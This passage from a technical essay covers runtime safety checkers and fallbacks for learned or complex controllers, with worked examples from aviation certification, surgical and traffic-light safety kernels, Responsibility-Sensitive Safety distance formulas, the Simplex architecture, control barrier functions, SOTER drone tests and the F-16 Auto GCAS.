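The standard covers much the same steps as EASA's guidance. Aviation grades components by how severe the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard's first release will apply only to components at levels C and D. EASA likewise won't initially accept learned components at levels A or B, and it won't let developers lower a part's level because the part sits inside a larger learned component. EASA plans to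 reconsider once it has more experience.

This limit gives the checker's supporters a strong reply, since learning assurance isn't yet available for the components whose failure would be worst. In the most concrete American example, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, but the function is only level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

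Regulators have doubts about the method too. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the joint standard concentrates more on the development process than on the finished network. The FAA wants developers to measure properties of the network they will install, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that regulators have given no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

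ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate output from a learned component, as well as ordinary design errors and hardware faults. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before a subject is ready for a full international standard.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification could in principle provide stronger evidence than any test set. A verification tool takes a neural network and a range of inputs and tries to prove that every input in the range gives an acceptable output. Researchers compare these tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition.

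Its benchmarks have ranged widely in size. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, are among the smallest, with five inputs and 300 neurons each. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable parameters, is one of the largest. What the tools try to prove about a network matters more than its size. For ACAS Xu, they can check a statement about flying, such as how the network must rate its options whenever another aircraft is distant and much slower. For VGG-16, they check that small changes to a particular picture don't change its label. That result doesn't apply to other pictures, and the tools can't check a statement about all images that contain a van because nobody can write down that set.

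Size also remains a problem, because many recent models for robots and vehicles have billions of parameters. Zheng and colleagues report severe difficulties of scale and specification in verifying such models directly. They would concentrate proofs on the smaller components and interfaces around the model. However, researchers can now verify small neural networks with a few physical inputs.

### The driving record

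Some developers can also cite their cars' record on public roads. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, studied its driverless taxis in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The paper covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025 and compares the taxis' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas.

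At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles in which an injury was reported (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). They also had significantly fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types. Results this large are hard to attribute to chance, and they are direct evidence of fewer injuries, which neither a proof about a checker nor a review of training data can provide.

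The evidence is weakest for fatal crashes. Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, its operator would need roughly 250 million miles without a death, more than four times the 56.7 million miles in the study. If a fleet had no deaths in that distance, its operator could rule out only rates above about five per 100 million miles.

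Software updates weaken this evidence just as they weaken a count of test hours, and Waymo kept changing its software while the miles accumulated. Supporters can reasonably treat a run of good versions as evidence about how the company develops and tests its software, but one bad update could still cause harm before it showed up in the crash statistics. The record also covers the whole vehicle, including any checks and fallbacks, so it can't show how safe the planner would be without them.

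### Monitors in the learning-assurance guidance

EASA's guidance itself calls for monitoring during operation. EASA expects developers to detect inputs outside the conditions they designed the network for, and to provide functions that keep the system safe when such inputs occur. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, read certification guidance as making such supervision mandatory. EASA also lets developers compensate for partly met learning-assurance objectives by changing the surrounding design. A checker could therefore replace some of the evidence about the network, but not the safety assessment of the whole system.

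Zheng and colleagues want to guard the learned component with a monitor but still test the component extensively. In their scheme, engineers use the test results to learn how it fails and to set the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes.

EASA asks for a monitor that checks whether current conditions resemble those in the training and test data. Unlike the car's stopping rule, it doesn't judge commands, so it would not trigger if the planner misread a van on a clear day in an ordinary street. EASA considers such monitoring relatively simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings and much more complicated when they are images. For images, it suggests a discriminator, a program that estimates whether an input resembles the data the network was built for. If the discriminator is also a neural network, its developers have a second learned component to assure.

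## Can the safety rule be written in terms the checker controls?

A safety kernel, unlike the monitor EASA asks for, needs a rule about what the machine may do. The rule has to refer to quantities the checker can read and commands it can block or issue. Hazards are seldom described in those terms. For example, a surgical magnet could tear through healthy brain tissue, but the software has no variable for torn tissue. Someone has to translate the hazard into a condition on sensor readings and commands, and the checker will not enforce anything the translation leaves out.

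### From a hazard to a rule

Knight and Wika derived the rules for their neurosurgical device from an analysis of the ways it could hurt a patient. They placed each hazard at the top of a fault tree, a diagram that branches downwards into the failures that could cause it. One of those failures was a slow reaction when the magnet speeds up. The path from there to a rule has four steps:

1. The hazard is that the magnet moves out of control and injures the brain.
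2. The condition on the whole system is that the magnet must not keep moving faster than 2 millimetres per second.
3. The kernel can't see or hold the magnet. It can read a position that vision software works out from X-ray images, and it controls the currents in the coils. In these terms, the rule is to set the currents to zero if the measured speed exceeds the limit.
4. The rule then needs a time limit, because a correct reaction that comes too late is no use.

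The third step introduces a new way to fail, since the vision software can lose track of the magnet. A separate rule therefore sets the currents to zero if the software can't find the magnet while it is moving.

In the fourth step, the speed rule conflicts with other rules. If the device switches an X-ray source on once for each image, the 0.2-second rule limits it to five images a second. The kernel needs two images to measure a speed, and a magnet that suddenly moved at 10 millimetres per second would travel at least 2 millimetres between them. More frequent images would also use up the patient's permitted X-ray dose sooner.

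Some conditions look too complicated for a small checker but have a simple equivalent. Knight explains in *Safety Analysis* that calculating the coil currents needed to produce a desired force is very complex, while calculating the force that given currents produce is simple. Before the magnet moves, a "reversal check" therefore calculates the force's direction from the requested currents and confirms that it is within 5 degrees of the direction the surgeon wants. A planner's reading of a camera image can't be checked this way, because no simple calculation leads from the label "open road" back to the image.

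### The rules Knight and Wika left out

Knight and Wika sorted their rules into twelve categories, which reflect where each failure sits in the fault tree. The categories near the top cover the operation of the system and its devices, device failures, the commands that software sends to devices, software errors and the response to failures. Those further down cover the data that the software receives from sensors, operators and other programs, the configuration data, operator errors and the information that operators see.

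The prototype's six categories were evidently the ones near the top, closest to the devices. These rules have a regular form. For example, a kernel can recognise a failed device in four ways: the device reports a fault, a check on its surroundings fails, it doesn't respond to a command, or a regular "heartbeat" signal stops. One general routine can cover all four once engineers fill in the details of the device.

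Wika and Knight chose which rules the kernel should enforce by considering how critical each rule was and whether enforcing it there would keep both the kernel and the application simple enough to verify. For example, a kernel could check that an operator's entry is within a permitted range, but this check might add more code than it was worth.

However, no kernel of this kind can catch certain mistakes in the omitted categories. For example, the surgeon might enter a target five millimetres to one side of the tumour. The coordinates are valid, the currents match them and the magnet moves slowly, so the mistake breaks no rule about currents, speeds or doses. To catch it, the kernel would need the tumour's location. At most, the kernel can support an external safeguard, such as a request for a second person to confirm the target.

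### Rules with deadlines

Ordinary language leaves timing vague. The reactor's coolant rule, for example, doesn't state how soon the shutdown must follow once the flow falls below 3,400 litres a minute. Temporal logic is a notation for making such statements exact. With a deadline of half a second, chosen here for illustration, the rule becomes:

□ (flow < 3,400 → ◇≤0.5 shutdown)

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its subscript means "at some moment within the next 0.5 seconds". The whole line means that at every moment, if the flow is below 3,400, a shutdown follows within half a second.

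Without the subscript, the rule would require only that a shutdown happens eventually, and a checker could never establish that the software had broken it, because the shutdown might still come. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) specified precisely which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping bad executions. Such a mechanism can act only on what has happened so far, so every breach of the policy must become definite at some moment.

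With the deadline in place, a breach becomes definite after half a second, but damage may have begun by then, so the kernel has to act earlier. If the mechanism that releases the control rods takes 0.2 seconds, the kernel has 0.3 seconds to detect the low flow and send the command.

Rules about the past, such as the 0.2-second rule for X-ray sources, are easier to check because the kernel already has the information it needs when the request arrives.

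### A traffic-light kernel

Ammann built a whole kernel mainly from rules of this backward-looking sort. A traffic-light controller does more than its three colours suggest. It responds to sensors in the road, to messages from a network and to approaching ambulances, and its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. The kernel inside it stores only a few things:

- the colour of the light for each direction of traffic, and when it last changed
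- whether the junction is in normal operation, in automatic flashing or in the flashing mode used at start-up and after faults
- whether there is an error, and when the last one occurred.

Traffic engineers supply a table of conflicting directions, such as north–south and east–west, and the times that each direction needs. The central rule is that one of any two conflicting lights is always red:

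for all conflicting directions *d*₁ and *d*₂: light(*d*₁) = red or light(*d*₂) = red

This applies in normal operation and in automatic flashing. It isn't enough for safety, because a light could turn green at the instant the other turned red, with cars still crossing the junction. Ammann therefore added timed preconditions, which are conditions that must hold before the kernel carries out a request. To turn a light red, the kernel requires that it has been yellow for at least the time set for that direction. To turn a light green, it requires that every conflicting light is red and has been red for its own clearance time:

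clock − last change(*d*) ≥ clearance(*d*), for every conflicting direction *d*

A final rule keeps the junction in flashing mode for a minimum period after an error.

At a junction where north–south traffic needs 4 seconds of yellow and then 2 seconds of red before any other traffic may go, the east–west light must stay red for 6 seconds after the north–south light turns yellow. If a faulty controller sends a command to turn the east–west light green after 5 seconds, the kernel blocks it because the north–south light has been red for only one second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in the second that the command would have cut.

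Traffic signals already had a separate hardware checker outside the controller, the Malfunction Management Unit, but it would have accepted this change. It enforces a minimum gap of 2.6 seconds for every direction at every junction. The minimum has to be low because drivers won't tolerate long delays at junctions that don't need them. The unit can therefore catch a gap of 2 seconds but not one of 5 seconds at a junction that needs 6. The internal kernel does better here only because it has the times this junction needs.

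The external unit, however, monitors the signals themselves, so it can detect a green lamp lit by a short circuit when the kernel's stored state would still show that lamp as red. Ammann therefore wanted to use the kernel in addition to the external unit.

Ammann also left out the traffic standard's minimum time for each green light, which his first draft had included. Turning a light yellow early isn't dangerous, and a controller sometimes has to do so to let an ambulance through. A kernel that enforced the minimum would have delayed the ambulance to keep traffic flowing smoothly.

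Ammann tried the rules on a short program that Leveson and two colleagues had published as an exercise in finding faults. They had found a sequence of requests that makes the north–south light go straight from green to red. The kernel would block that change because the light was never yellow. It would also block any other breach of its rules, including any they had missed.

### Rules from the safety case

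A rule that is easy to check can still be the wrong rule. On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 was over the Netherlands, about 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London, when one of its four engines ran down. A few minutes later, another began to lose power. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how the pilots opened valves connecting the engines' fuel supplies. The second engine recovered, and they landed safely in Amsterdam with three engines running.

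The aircraft still had fuel, but the inner wing tanks feeding the two engines were empty because fuel had stopped moving into them from the other tanks. Two computers managed these transfers, with one in charge. The output circuits of the one in charge had failed, so its commands did not reach the fuel system and its fault messages did not reach the warning system. It may have stayed in charge because the other computer was in worse condition.

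Littlewood and Rushby (2010) point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the computer was still producing correct commands, so a checker that compared them with the computer's own requirements would have found nothing wrong. They expect this to be common in aircraft, where critical software generally meets the requirements for each unit and serious problems appear at a higher level.

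They would take the checker's rules from the safety case instead. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole system is safe. For the A340, it would surely include minimum levels in the tanks feeding the engines and an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. These conditions are about fuel, so a failed output circuit, a stuck valve or a programming error would eventually violate them. A checker using these conditions could have raised the alarm while the feeding tanks still held some fuel.

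The A340 had a backup that detected low fuel, but the AAIB found that the warning computer ignored it because at least one of the two fuel computers appeared to be working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. So the aircraft measured the right quantity, but the warning to the pilots also depended on the health of its computers.

Littlewood and Rushby concede that such a checker is redundant if the safety case is sound, because the main system will then never break the rule. They want it to protect against mistakes in the safety case's reasoning about that system. It gives less protection if it shares sensors with the main system, or if its alarm reaches the pilots through the same faulty equipment.

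### A safe distance between cars

Fuel levels and traffic lights belong to the system being protected. A car's checker also has to account for other drivers, whose movements it can't control, so it can't fully meet Ammann's first condition.

The best-known attempt to get round this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, provided other drivers stay within reasonable limits. It does not aim to prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. RSS turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is poor, into mathematical conditions.

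For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum gap:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes at a rate of up to *B*. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* throughout that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

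Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the response time is 0.8 seconds. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, then brakes at its guaranteed minimum of 6 m/s². The front car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s². The rear car travels 20.6 metres before braking and 59.0 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 39.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 20.6 + 59.0 − 39.1, or about 41 metres, compared with 50 metres under the two-second rule.

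If the gap becomes too short, the car must make the "proper response", which is to limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. That it never hits the car in front can be proved by taking these episodes in turn. Each begins at a gap from which braking can still prevent a collision, so each ends without one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the approach as breaking the goal of safety into concrete, checkable conditions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the safety of the following distance as a formal theorem, with another for cars approaching head-on, where both must brake.

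The checker cannot control the front car, so RSS relies on an assumption about how that car will behave. The checker can measure the gap and the speeds and can apply its own car's brakes. Everything else the rule depends on is set by parameters, and the guarantee holds only while their values are accurate.

### The dispute over the parameters

Changing one parameter at a time in the example shows how much depends on them:

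| Assumption | Minimum gap at 90 km/h |
|---|---|
| Original values | 41 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 80 m |
| Response takes 2 seconds | 85 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 100 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high value for the front car's braking makes the assumption almost certain to hold but stops traffic from flowing normally, because the car then treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values define what one driver may assume about another. Different values could apply to human drivers, automated cars, wet roads and ice.

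In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) doubt that anyone can know the right values. The front car may have better tyres or upgraded brakes. Most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than about 9.8 metres per second squared, but some on public roads probably can. The rear car's braking is uncertain too, since its brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. A downhill slope reduces it further, and so does a bend, where the tyres use some of their grip to turn. If engineers choose values that cover an icy hill, people won't want to ride in the car on a dry, flat road.

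Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the driving conditions into many small regions, each with strict limits and its own parameters, so that the proof holds within a region without any probabilities. They reject putting probability distributions into the formula because it gives up much of the benefit of having a proof. They also object to calling a value the worst case when it is only very unlikely to be exceeded. With separate regions, the uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified the one it is in, such as dry asphalt or a wet slope. This makes the assumption easier to examine, but the checker then depends on another judgement about the surroundings.

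*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic movements, takes a more permissive approach. It infers braking limits and other RSS parameters from the recent motion of nearby vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. This is reasonable for prediction but would be risky in a checker. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so a minute of gentle braking is almost no evidence of how hard a car can brake in an emergency.

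Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two vehicles come to rest, but they can collide before that. Suppose the car in the example can brake at 8 metres per second squared and is following a loaded lorry that can brake at only 4. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the car would stop well short of the lorry's stopping point. But the lorry starts to slow while the car is still accelerating, and the car catches up before its better brakes take effect. The car needs a gap of 4.8 metres to avoid a collision.

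The original proof assumed that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. This holds if regulators set one high value for the front car's braking to cover every vehicle on the road. It can fail if engineers adjust that value to the vehicle ahead so that the rear car can follow more closely, as a less cautious checker would. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula that also covers the period when both cars are braking.

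### When the rule is incomplete

Formal analysis finds some gaps in a set of rules but not others. When Ammann worked through the proofs for his kernel, he found he had to add a condition that no direction of traffic conflicts with itself. Without it, an entry in the table could require a light to be red whenever it was green, so the light could never turn green. The proofs exposed this mistake because the mistake made a normal operation impossible. If an engineer forgot to list two crossing directions as conflicting, the omission would not block any operation. The kernel would let both lights be green at once, and every proof would still be valid.

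Ammann's rules also have a smaller gap. When automatic flashing ends, the kernel turns every light red at once. A driver facing a flashing yellow light gets no steady yellow first, because the rule on yellow times applies only during normal operation. The clearance time still delays the next green light, but an engineer may set it to zero. Ammann considers deriving the rules crucial but outside the scope of his paper, and we can't tell from his proof whether the missing steady yellow matters at a real junction.

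Adding more rules doesn't always help, because they can contradict one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a duty to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. If the car in front were braking at the same moment, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS avoids this on a single-lane road by setting only an upper limit on acceleration for each nearby vehicle, so the car can obey all the limits by obeying the lowest. The drawback is that the checker does nothing to escape a car coming from behind.

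A second checker with separately written rules can cover some of the gaps. The external traffic-light unit also looks for conflicting signals, so it could catch a pair missing from the kernel's table, unless both tables came from the same faulty plan. Ammann suggests logging every request the kernel refuses. This would reveal faults in the controller but not missing rules, because the kernel would carry out the dangerous request instead of refusing it. To find missing rules, engineers have to investigate accidents and near misses in which the checker did not intervene.

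## Is there always a safe action to fall back on?

A car keeps moving after the checker refuses a command, so the fallback has to brake, and it has to start early enough to stop the car safely. In every control cycle, the checker therefore has to determine whether the fallback could still do that one cycle later if the planner's command goes through.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the mid-1990s. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Each control cycle has four steps:

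1. The complex component proposes a command.
2. The fallback calculates its own command for the same situation.
3. The checker predicts the state that the machine would reach by the next cycle under the proposed command.
4. If that state is in the recoverable set, the actuators receive the proposed command. Otherwise they receive the fallback's command.

The proof goes one step at a time, like the one for the X-ray source. Suppose the machine is in the recoverable set now. The checker passes the proposed command only if the next state is also in the set, and otherwise switches to the fallback, which keeps the machine in the set. The machine therefore stays in the set in every later cycle, whatever the planner proposes.

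*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) assumes that the machine begins in a recoverable state, and the safety argument depends on this. The paper also points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex component. The proof does not cover a fault that stops the checker or the fallback.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that the recoverable set takes the machine's inertia into account. The set also depends on the fallback. At high speed, a car that can only brake needs a longer gap than one that can also steer round an obstacle. The second car therefore has a larger recoverable set, but its fallback is harder to verify.

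### When the car has to brake

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards the stationary delivery van. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the car holds its speed, and then slow it by 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* = 20 × 0.2 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres.

The fallback must start before the gap falls below 37.3 metres. The checker has to act slightly earlier, because it can't intervene again until the next cycle. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car will cover 2.0 metres during the cycle and then need 38.0 metres to stop from its new speed. The checker should pass the command only if the gap is at least 40.1 metres when the cycle begins.

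A common shortcut is to ignore the proposed command and shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state could change in one cycle. If the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the checker would then take over at any gap below 40.1 metres. This makes the checker simpler but causes some unnecessary interventions. At 39 metres, for example, it would interrupt a planner that was already braking at 3 m/s², although that command is safe for another cycle.

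All these figures depend on how well the tyres grip the road. If rain reduces the braking to an assumed 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 37.3 to 54 metres. A checker that still used the dry-road figure would start braking 37.3 metres from the van, and the car would hit it at about 42 kilometres an hour. The Simplex proof would still be valid, but only for a car with the dry-road grip it assumes.

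Engineers could have the checker always assume a wet road. On a dry day, it would intervene up to 17 metres too early, or hold the car to 16.5 m/s at a gap where 20 m/s would be safe. If they instead use a sensor to choose between the wet and dry figures, that sensor becomes part of the trusted base.

### Three ways to decide when to act

The car's recoverable set can be written in one line of algebra, which is unusual. For other machines, engineers have three main ways to find the set's boundary.

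**A set computed in advance.** Engineers work out the recoverable set before the machine goes into service, and the checker only tests whether the predicted state is inside it. This takes little computing power on board, but finding the set is difficult. A table with 100 values for each quantity needs 10,000 entries to cover a gap and a speed, and a trillion to cover an aircraft described by six quantities.

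Designers can instead look for a simple region of states that the system provably never leaves under the fallback, though this region usually omits some safe states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring, whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. They find an ellipse that the weight never leaves under its fallback, covering about 69% of the permitted square. Some of the states outside the ellipse are also safe, so a checker that used it would intervene in them unnecessarily.

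The checker predicts the next state under the planner's command and then simulates the fallback from there. It passes the command if the simulated machine obeys the safety rule throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safely, such as standing still. For the car, this means simulating about 3.5 seconds of braking in every cycle. If the simulation fails, the checker switches to the fallback, which the previous cycle's simulation has already shown to work.

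This method checks one state at a time, so engineers don't have to map the whole recoverable set. They can also account for changes more easily, because they can update the slope of the road or the grip of the tyres without recomputing everything. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it runs. The simulation also produces separate points, so it can miss a danger that lies between them. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s moves 20 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulation with that time step could skip over a mast. Shorter time steps or wider buffers around obstacles reduce this risk.

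The checker can allow for uncertainty by calculating a region containing every state the machine might reach, instead of a single path. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the checker switches to the fallback if the car's region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle might reach.

If the checker can simulate an escape path, the program that proposes the path doesn't have to be verified and could even be a neural network. When the simulation shows that a proposed path is safe, the checker can store it. If the program finds no safe path in a later cycle, the machine follows the stored one. The simulation and the equipment that follows the path must then be verified instead.

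**A control barrier function.** Both methods so far lead to a sudden switch, which can wear out actuators and throw passengers forward. A control barrier function lets the checker adjust the command gradually. In each cycle, the checker solves this problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² over all *u* in *U*

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

- *u*₀ is the planner's command and *u* is the command the actuators will receive. Minimising the squared difference keeps the change as small as possible.
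- *U* is the set of commands the machine can physically carry out.
- *x* is the current state, and *h*(*x*) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* is the rate at which the state changes. The first part happens without any command, and the second is the effect of the command.
- ∇*h*(*x*) · (…) turns this into the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks.
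- *α*(*h*(*x*)) sets how fast the margin may shrink. It is zero at the edge and increases with the margin.

The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when there is plenty of it and not at all when it has run out.

For the car, leaving out the 0.2-second delay, the margin is the gap minus the braking distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/12. It changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/6, where *u* is the car's acceleration. If the engineers choose *α*(*h*) = *kh*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 6(*kh*/*v* − 1). The following table gives the highest acceleration that the checker would allow at 20 m/s for two choices of *k*:

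| Gap to the van | *k* = 0.5 per second | *k* = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 83 m | 1.5 m/s² | no practical limit |
| 73 m | 0 | no practical limit |
| 53 m | −3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| 43 m | −4.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 38 m | −5.3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 33 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

With the lower value, the checker prevents the car from accelerating once it is 73 metres from the van, then brakes progressively. With the higher value, it intervenes later and brakes more abruptly. With either value, braking reaches its maximum at the edge of the recoverable set. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the problem has a solution everywhere inside the set.

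The margin has to include the speed for this to work. If the engineers used the gap alone as *h*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which the acceleration can't alter at that instant, so the checker couldn't use the condition to choose a command. They therefore still have to find a recoverable set before they can write down *h*. A control barrier function solves abrupt switching but not the harder problem of finding that set. Hobbs and colleagues add that a separate fallback should be ready in case the machine is pushed outside the set and no command satisfies the condition.

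In a simple model of a car approaching a wall, switching and barrier functions both kept the car safe, though the barrier functions were slightly more cautious because of the *α* term. Designers also combine methods. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some checkers first make a one-step prediction, which takes little computation, and run a longer calculation only if the predicted state is outside the known set.

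### Handing control back

Once the fallback has taken over, the system needs a rule for when the planner may drive again. If the planner regained control as soon as its command passed the test, a planner that kept commanding full throttle would get control back after one cycle of braking, lose it in the next, and repeat this several times a second. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore uses one condition for interrupting the planner and another for returning control to it.

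Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, in *SOTER*, worked out conditions for a safe return. SOTER is a programming framework for robots that generates the checker's switching code automatically. The checker runs at fixed intervals and follows two rules:

- It switches to the fallback if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the recoverable set within two intervals.
- It returns control only when the robot is in an inner region, from which no sequence of commands could take it out of the set within two intervals.

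Two intervals are necessary because the checker runs only once per interval, and the fallback may take up to one more interval to start. The second rule guarantees that the planner keeps control for at least one interval after regaining it. Desai and colleagues also require that the fallback eventually bring the robot into the inner region. The safety proof doesn't depend on this requirement, but without it the planner might never regain control. The requirement sets no time limit. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticizes existing methods for designing fallbacks because they generally ignore deadlines for correcting the machine's course.

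Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone. With an unverified controller, the drone finished one course in 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between the two. SOTER kept most of the speed because its checker promptly returned control to the unverified controller.

They then simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The unverified components were in control more than 96% of the time. The fallbacks took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the checker had correctly switched to the fallback, but the computer had not run it in time. The proof assumed that each program ran on schedule, which the simulation's ordinary operating system didn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a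 real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but had not tested one. The simulation was also fairly easy, with no wind and only stationary obstacles whose positions the drone had been given.

Some systems deliberately make it harder for the planner to regain control. In a "latched" design, the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time passing, the system reaching a safe position or a human operator approving the release. This suits cases where the checker's intervention is evidence that the planner is broken.

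### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016, is the best-known Simplex design in service. The US Air Force began installing it on its F-16s in late 2014. The pilot is the complex component, and the fallback is always the same roll and pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

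Auto GCAS uses the second method, simulation. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, Auto GCAS starts the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre ends as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, so the system is latched only briefly.

Fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, so the designers had to avoid interrupting them. They measured the timing of an intervention by the "time available", which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and increases with the height to spare. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available wouldn't be a nuisance,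 because an alert pilot would already have acted. At 400 knots, an F-16 covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds.

The margin was so small because pilots might switch the system off if it intervened unnecessarily. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

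Auto GCAS therefore deliberately fails Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked. This makes sense with a trained pilot aboard, who can see things the terrain map leaves out. It would be harder to justify for a learned planner, since the checker is needed because nobody knows when to trust the planner.

The fallback can also be dangerous. If the navigation system failed and gave the wrong attitude for the aircraft, Auto GCAS might roll the F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS is therefore designed not to act when equipment it depends on has failed, or during landing and aerial refuelling, which leaves the aircraft with no automatic protection in those conditions.

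Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98%. This is far short of the one failure in a billion hours that regulators want from life-critical equipment, but Auto GCAS acts only after the pilot has failed to. Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple fallback can work in service when the hazard is a fixed, mapped surface and there is empty sky to escape into, but a car in traffic has neither of these advantages.

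### When stopping is impossible or dangerous

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to end in a movement it can safely continue, usually a circle clear of terrain and other aircraft. The checker passes the planner's command only if the aeroplane could still reach such a circle afterwards. For a spacecraft, the fallback may end in a safe orbit.

This can force the checker to act long before any danger is visible. An aircraft flying at 60 m/s and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle about 1.3 kilometres across. If the planner proposes entering a valley narrower than that, and the aircraft can't climb out, the checker has to reject the plan before the aircraft enters. Inside the valley, the aircraft may be hundreds of metres from the nearest rock and still not have room to circle. Circling is also safe only while the fuel lasts, so the recoverable set should include only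 states with enough fuel left to land.

In SOTER, the fallback for the drone's battery running low is to land. The checker triggers a landing when the charge, minus the most the drone could use in the next two intervals, falls below the charge needed to land from its maximum height. The drone may resume its mission only when the battery is above 85%.

Several fallbacks can give the planner more freedom than one. A system for avoiding collisions between aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres, and experimental ground-avoidance systems for small drones and cargo aircraft have three or more. The checker can wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then use it. But two fallbacks can conflict, as when an aircraft needs to climb over a hill and turn away from forbidden airspace at the same moment. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might clear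 the hill by entering the forbidden airspace. A single program that accounts for both dangers could find a better escape, but it would take more work to develop and prove correct.

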